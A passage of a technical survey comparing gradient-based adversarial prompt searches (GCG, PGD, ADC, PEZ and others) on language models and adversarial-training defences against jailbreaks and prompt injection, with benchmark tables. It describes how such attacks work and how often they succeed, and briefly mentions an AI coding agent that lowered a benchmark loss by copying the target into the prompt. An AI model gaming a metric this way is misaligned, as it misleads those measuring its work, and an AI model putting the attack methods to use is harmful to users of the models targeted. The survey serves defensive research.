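The benchmark draws the ten target tokens at random from the vocabulary, and the prompt contains only the 15 optimised tokens. A random sequence has no meaning that a method could exploit, so the test isolates how well each method optimises. Panfilov and colleagues implemented 33 published methods and tested them on five models. They made one change to PGD, reducing the weight on the first target token's loss from 5 to 1, which weights all ten target tokens equally, as the benchmark does.

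The table shows each method's average loss on the test targets with its default settings. The 2019 trigger search is the linearised search by Wallace and colleagues.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Simplex PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
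| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| 2019 trigger search | 12.01 | 8.12 | 8.99 | 4.73 | 7.29 | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |

The paper's formula sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but the values make sense only as averages per token. A model that gave each of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 11.9 per token, and GBDA and PEZ did little better than that on Qwen. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, so even GCG was usually far from producing the whole sequence. The exception is ADC on Gemma 2 2B, where its loss of 0.27 corresponds to about 76% per token.

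GCG, PGD and ADC all had losses above 7 on Qwen, but much better prompts exist. In a later experiment, an AI coding agent asked to design a new search method reached a loss of 0.04 on the same model by starting with a copy of the target inside the prompt. This was possible because the prompt was longer than the target. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the trick from their main comparison because it doesn't measure how well a method searches.

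### A tie between GCG and PGD

The mean losses for GCG, PGD and ADC differ by at most 0.04, while the standard deviations of their results on individual models range from 0.3 to 3.0, so the means don't show which method is better. PGD had the lowest loss of the three on Qwen and Llama 2, followed by GCG and then ADC. The order was reversed on Llama 3 and both Gemma models. For an attack on a single model, the results for that model are therefore more informative than the mean.

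GCG beat both the trigger search and AutoPrompt on all five models. All three methods shortlist tokens with HotFlip's estimate and then measure the true loss, but their mean losses range from 4.43 to 9.24. PGD and GBDA both search over token probabilities, and their mean losses differ by 6.57. These differences within each family are far larger than the 0.01 gap between GCG and PGD, so an attacker can't predict much about how well a method will do from knowing only whether it uses linearised swaps or continuous descent.

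The table gives only indirect evidence on the 2019 remark that the linear estimate converges faster than projected gradient descent, because it doesn't repeat that comparison. PEZ is the closest method in the benchmark to nearest-neighbour projection, and its mean loss is about 3 higher than the trigger search's. The whole gap comes from Llama 2, Gemma 7B and Llama 3. The two methods are level on Qwen, and PEZ's loss is lower by more than 1 on Gemma 2 2B. Unlike the 2019 version of projected gradient descent, PEZ keeps a continuous copy of each embedding. Part of the trigger search's lead may also come from testing candidates, which PEZ doesn't do, rather than from the linear estimate.

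Unlike PEZ, simplex PGD, which runs continuous descent on token probabilities, reached a lower loss than the 2019 linearised trigger search on every model, by between 2.85 and 4.89. Its advantage over PEZ could come from that choice of space, from checking the discrete text at every iteration and keeping the best, or from better default settings. The benchmark doesn't test these separately.

These losses are for one budget, so they don't show how quickly a method converges. A much smaller budget could produce a different order.

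The results also depend on how faithfully Panfilov and colleagues implemented each method, and on whether its default settings suit this task. In the experiments in the *Faster-GCG* paper, the method reached a lower loss than plain GCG on Llama 2. In this benchmark, it averaged 10.83 across the five models, and its loss on Llama 2 was 12.38, against 4.15 for GCG. Both tests used Llama 2, so a difference in the scale of the embeddings is unlikely to explain the reversal, but the random targets, the settings or the implementation might. The same factors could have raised the losses of PEZ and GBDA, so their results are stronger evidence about these particular versions than about the ideas behind them.

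### The effect of tuning

Panfilov and colleagues also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. Each method had 100 trials, all on Qwen. The table shows the change in test loss from the default settings to the tuned ones, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean loss after tuning |
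|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | −2.30 | −1.10 | −1.49 | −0.10 | −0.83 | 3.26 |
| ADC | −3.38 | +4.26 | +2.77 | +1.00 | +3.17 | 6.03 |

Tuning on one model improved GCG on all five. ADC gained more than GCG on Qwen but did worse on every other model. This may be because the best step size for a continuous search depends on the model, as Wen and colleagues found when they projected embeddings after every step. GCG has no step size, and its main settings, the number of candidates and how it selects them, seem to transfer better.

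PGD's default result qualified it as one of the 25 tuned methods, but the paper reports test losses only for the 12 best tuned configurations, which don't include PGD. The tie between PGD and GCG therefore holds only for default settings. Those defaults may favour PGD, since Geisler and colleagues chose their settings after a large search on a language model of similar size. Tuned GCG has a mean loss 1.18 lower than untuned PGD, but without a published result for tuned PGD, we can't conclude that GCG is the better method.

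Among the tuned versions of published methods, I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, had the lowest mean loss, at 2.51. An AI agent that could rewrite the algorithms as well as adjust their settings produced lower losses, and its two best methods, both based on ADC, averaged 1.85. The agent had first tried improving GCG, then switched to ADC and found much lower losses. Even with default settings, ADC had the lowest loss of any of these methods on Gemma 2 2B.

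This suggests that the relaxed approach had more room for improvement, but the agent didn't test the alternatives equally. It tried combining PGD with a technique that rescales gradients inside the model only once, and reached a loss of 8.66 on its training targets. It combined ADC with the same technique and then tried seven more settings, the best of which reached 0.54. The agent also developed its methods on three of the five models, while Optuna used only Qwen. On Llama 2, the agent's two best methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, worse than default PGD at 3.54 and tuned GCG at 3.05.

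The gain from tuning GCG is more than a hundred times the difference between its mean at default settings and PGD's mean. Panfilov and colleagues therefore urge researchers who propose a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of older ones. By that standard, the 2024 result in which PGD narrowly beat GCG is inconclusive, because a search for good settings was reported only for PGD.

### Recovering a prompt from a model's output

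*GPT, But Backwards* requires the search to find the exact prompt that produced a given output. This is stricter than a jailbreak or token-forcing task, where any prompt that lowers the loss enough will do. The main test used a small model, TinyStories-33M, and 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens. In one version, the search could use the model's scores for the entire vocabulary (the logits) at one output position, and in the other it had only 25 tokens of output text.

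The paper matches compute by running time. It allows PEZ and its own method, SODA (the softmax relaxation mentioned earlier), up to 100,000 iterations, and sets the number of iterations for GCG and ARCA so that they would take about as long in the worst case. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Whole prompt recovered, from logits | Tokens correct, from logits | Whole prompt recovered, from text |
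|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 83.8 | 3.6 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 29.1 | 1.7 |
| ARCA | 10.1 | 15.9 | 1.6 |

PEZ recovered slightly more whole prompts than GCG from logits, and fewer from text. But from logits, GCG put far more individual tokens in the right place. In prompts that each method failed to recover fully, PEZ got about 4% of the tokens right and GCG about 20%. GCG seems to have often found part of a prompt and then stalled, while PEZ tended to find either all of it or almost none.

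Ordinary gradient descent on the embeddings, which doesn't measure every gradient at a real token as PEZ does, recovered 24.6% of the prompts from logits. The paper concludes that gradients measured at continuous points are more useful here than gradients measured only at real tokens. Comparing embedding descent with PEZ supports this conclusion, but PEZ's lead over GCG doesn't, because both methods measure gradients at real tokens.

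SODA's large lead might seem to show that token probabilities are a better space to search than embeddings. The paper's own tests point elsewhere. With the relaxation alone and the standard Adam optimiser, the search recovered 23.4% of prompts, about the same as descent on the embeddings. The gain came from three changes to the optimisation:

- After each step, SODA shrinks the scores behind the token probabilities slightly towards zero. Without this, recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.
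- It regularly clears Adam's running averages of past gradients. Without these resets, recovery was 44.2%.
- It leaves out a correction that Adam normally applies to those averages early in a run. With the correction restored, recovery was 45.5%.

As in the benchmark by Panfilov and colleagues, the details of the optimiser mattered more than the broad type of search. All the methods had some tuning on a separate set of random prompts, but the tuning ranges differed, and the researchers knew their own method best.

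Exact recovery may also reward different search behaviour than an attack does. With full logits, apparently only the original prompt has zero loss, and a search that settles on any other prompt has failed. An attacker forcing a short output can usually choose among many prompts. Recovery from text alone is closer to an attack, since different prompts can produce the same words. In that setting GCG did better than PEZ, although both recovered fewer than 2% of prompts.

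### Finding inputs that activate a feature

*ADAPT* searched for prompts that activate features of Gemma 2 2B, giving each method about 80 seconds per feature. None of the methods used projected gradient descent, so the results can't rank PGD against linearised swaps, but they show how much a linearised search can vary between runs.

The experiment covered 50 features, most of them difficult, with three GCG runs from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same starting prompt differed only in GCG's random choice of swaps, yet their final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model gave a stronger result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. This effect of the starting point is a further reason for caution about the 2024 comparison, in which GCG started from a row of exclamation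 marks and the other methods started from random values.

The gap between the methods also depends on the task. BEAST, the gradient-free search that builds prompts from likely tokens, was not far behind GCG on these features. On the random targets of Panfilov and colleagues, however, BEAST had a mean loss of 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG, and also did worse than PEZ. It makes sense to search likely text for something that activates a feature, because features respond to patterns in the text a model learned from. Likely text is much less useful for finding a prompt that makes a model produce ten unrelated tokens.

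## Does training for robustness need the projection back to real text?

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used on images, means attacking a model while it learns and training it to answer the altered inputs correctly. When training a text model, engineers can run PGD on the embeddings and skip the conversion to tokens, because only an attacker needs to end up with text a person can type.

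Let $\mathcal L$ again be the loss of the correct answer $y$. The two kinds of training differ only in the attack they try to withstand:

$$\text{text: } \max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal L(\theta, x', y), \qquad \text{embeddings: } \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal L(\theta, e+\delta, y).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of texts an attacker might write in place of $x$, and $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding at position $i$. If every text in $A(x)$ can be reached by swaps no longer than $\varepsilon$, the embedding maximum is at least as high as the text maximum, so lowering the embedding maximum protects against all those texts. The guarantee doesn't cover longer swaps. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, "fine" is 0.5 from "good" and 1.21 from "dull", so a limit of 0.6 covers only the swap from "fine" to "good". A limit of 1.3 would cover both swaps, but it would also train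 a sentiment classifier to label "dull" as positive.

### HotFlip's comparison on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level news classifier in four ways, then attacked each version with HotFlip on the full test set. To make HotFlip examples for training, they swapped 20% of the characters in each text. They computed the gradient once and made all the best-scoring swaps at the same time, which is faster than a beam search but weaker. For the embedding version, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues from words to characters.

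| Examples added in training | Error on unaltered stories (%) | Attack's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| Random character changes | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on real swaps lowered the attack's success rate by 29 points, compared with 11 for training on perturbed embeddings. It also gave the lowest error on unaltered stories, though it misclassified only about 29 fewer of the 7,600 stories than the embedding version. Both methods need one gradient per example, so producing real text added almost no computation. Training on text takes much more computation when the search takes many steps or runs the model on many candidates.

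The test favours HotFlip training, because the attacker used the same kind of edit and the same gradient estimate as the training. Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of both training and testing because these take longer to generate. They also report tuning the share of characters to swap, but not the size of the embedding perturbation. The attacker's one advantage over the training examples was beam search, which they give as the main reason the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

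### Edits that neither method trained on

A fairer test uses attacks that differ from the training examples. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) report such tests in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, using film reviews and DeBERTa, a language model adapted for classification. They trained one version on reviews altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters. The other three attacks in the table replace words. The figures are percentage accuracy under attack.

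| Training | DeepWordBug | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| DeepWordBug text | 37.4 | 34.7 | 22.4 | 26.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 26.1 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 |
| Mixtures of synonyms | 26.8 | 33.6 | 15.1 | 23.5 |

Training on real text beat PGD by 11 points against the attack that produced the text, but by less than three points against two of the word attacks, and it did slightly worse than PGD against the other. Most of its advantage therefore came from training on the attack used in the test. The last row shows ASCC, which allows only mixtures of a word's synonyms to keep perturbations closer to what an attacker could write. It did no better than ordinary PGD overall.

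Raina and colleagues also show how a model can look robust when it isn't. They rescaled an ordinary model's output scores to make it extremely confident without changing its predictions. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 65.6%, because its probabilities hardly moved and so gave the attack little information for choosing edits. They recommend correcting a model's confidence before attacking it. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report doing this, so some of the differences in the 2017 table could come from differences in the models' confidence.

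Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained retrievers, which find passages for a query; rerankers, which reorder those passages; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. PGD training took one step in embedding space, and HotFlip training made one round of gradient-guided swaps. The table gives the average number of edits an attacker needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. In the "likely words" attack, a language model proposes replacements that fit the context.

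| Model and attack | No adversarial training | PGD | HotFlip swaps | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, HotFlip | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Retriever, random edits | 62.7 | 80.2 | 66.4 | 161 |
| Retriever, likely words | 33.9 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 | 106 |
| Reranker, random edits | 122 | 168 | 202 | 270 |
| Reranker, likely words | 87.6 | 90.9 | 111 | 115 |
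| Reward model, HotFlip | 93.8 | 123 | 258 | 176 |
| Reward model, random edits | 97.9 | 148 | 226 | 256 |
| Reward model, likely words | 48.6 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 71.4 |

On the reranker and the reward model, HotFlip training beat PGD even against edits that neither method had used in training. On the retriever, PGD did better against those edits. Surprisingly, training on random edits to characters and words (last column), which needs no gradient, beat PGD in every row, whereas random character changes had barely helped in 2017. For these models, training on real text seems to have mattered more than following the gradient.

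PGD training has a different advantage in that it improved results on ordinary search tasks. The retriever scored 58.1 with it, compared with 57.0 without adversarial training and 56.8 with HotFlip training. Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its loss on ordinary data, so the comparison doesn't hold the strength of robustness training equal.

### Continuous training of language models

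With large language models, cost becomes the main argument for staying in embedding space. R2D2, a 2024 defence, trains a model to refuse harmful requests that carry suffixes found by GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced those suffixes with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Their method, CAT, minimises

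$$-\log p(y_{\text{safe}} \mid e+\delta) + \log p(y_{\text{harm}} \mid e+\delta) - \log p(y_{\text{u}} \mid x_{\text{u}}) ,$$

apart from weights and cut-offs on the terms. The first two terms make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the request is perturbed. The third trains on ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original preferences.

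Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes for one R2D2 example and 20 for one CAT example. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. The gap in measured hours is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) lists 128 processor-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same model, Zephyr-7B. The count probably overstates R2D2's computation, because at the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured, that many passes would take about 870 hours on one processor, nearly seven times the 128 listed.

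Training on perturbed embeddings gave strong protection against attacks that use real tokens. Before CAT, GCG succeeded on 25% to 87.5% of harmful requests, depending on the model (Gemma 2B, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B). After CAT, it succeeded on 17.5% for Mistral and 5% for each of the other three. Each test used only 40 requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

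The perturbation was responsible for the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single perturbation step. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, though the published p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from just four versions of Gemma.

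### Short perturbations and long jumps

These results are hard to explain by distance alone. For the 7-billion-parameter models, CAT moved each embedding by at most 5–7.5% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, so a swap between them is at least about 19 times as long as the perturbation. This gap could support the view that embedding perturbations don't cover real token swaps, and Raina and colleagues note that other researchers have blamed the limited success of embedding-space training on unrealistic perturbations.

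The case for coverage is that small perturbations can change the loss as much as several token swaps, because PGD moves every position at once and can move each one straight along the gradient. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, the loss is linear, and the gradient at every position has length 1, with distance measured in average embedding lengths. Moving each embedding by 0.075 along its gradient changes the loss by $20 \times 0.075 = 1.5$. A swap of length 1.41 whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 changes it by 0.14. Together, the 20 perturbations have about the same effect as ten swaps, although none of them brings an embedding near another token.

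In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a proof in favour of coverage. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. Their upper bound on its error under attack falls as the perturbations allowed in training grow. However, the model's inputs are continuous vectors, which it embeds with a linear map. The model has no finite vocabulary, so it lacks the long jumps between isolated tokens that are in dispute.

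Experiments suggest that continuous training leaves models more vulnerable to natural-sounding rewordings than to token swaps. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed CAT's distance limit, so only the number of steps limited the perturbation. GCG's token swaps succeeded on 4% of requests to the trained Llama 3 8B and 9% to Qwen2.5 14B, while natural-sounding prompts succeeded on 88% and 92%. A diffusion language model, which can fill in text before a given ending, wrote these prompts to fit a harmful answer. Allowing larger perturbations evidently doesn't protect against such rewordings, probably because a perturbation keeps the number and order of the tokens, while a new phrasing can change both.

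### Mixing real text with perturbed embeddings

An engineer can cover rewordings by perturbing the embeddings of reworded text. MixAT does this with paraphrases that use persuasion to make a harmful request sound acceptable. About half of its training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request, and PGD then perturbs the embeddings in both cases. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B in percentages. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite requests, and "any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds.

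| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 | – |
| R2D2 (token swaps) | 0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 | $192 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

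Training on real text alone was not enough for robustness. GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests against a model trained only on paraphrases. Training on token swaps, as R2D2 does, stopped GCG but left the model vulnerable to paraphrases. MixAT resisted both attacks far better and cost about half as much to train as CAT, partly because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760.

Including real token swaps in training still improved robustness. When GCG examples made up 10% of the mixture, GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B, but training took nearly eight times as much computation. The gain on Zephyr is only four requests out of 40. Training on shorter suffixes might reduce the computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Fu and colleagues, in which training on suffixes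 of one length protected against quadratically longer ones.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues run CAT on prompts generated by the diffusion model. When they trained Llama 3 8B on those prompts without perturbations, new prompts of the same kind succeeded 23% of the time, but an attack that makes many random alterations succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the perturbations cut the random attack's success rate to zero and GCG's from 20% to 8%, but the diffusion prompts' rate rose to 32%. As in the HotFlip experiment, part of the test matched the training, since the same technique generated the prompts for both.

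Training on perturbed embeddings doesn't always work better than training on real text. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. They added ten trainable vectors to the hidden instructions and tried six set-ups on Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the set-up, attacks succeeded in 2.2–7.0% of tests, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text examples and 98.1% with no defence. One of the two set-ups that reached 2.2% also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

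Training on fixed examples had already reached 1.8%, so this test left little room to show an improvement. Attacks that adapt to the model are much stronger, and succeed more than 95% of the time against an earlier model trained on fixed examples. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the embedding-trained models resist such attacks. For their final defence, they trained on real text, making up to 240 attempts per example to find a strong injection. This training cut the success of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. A language model writes every candidate injection as text, so the search uses neither gradients nor projection.
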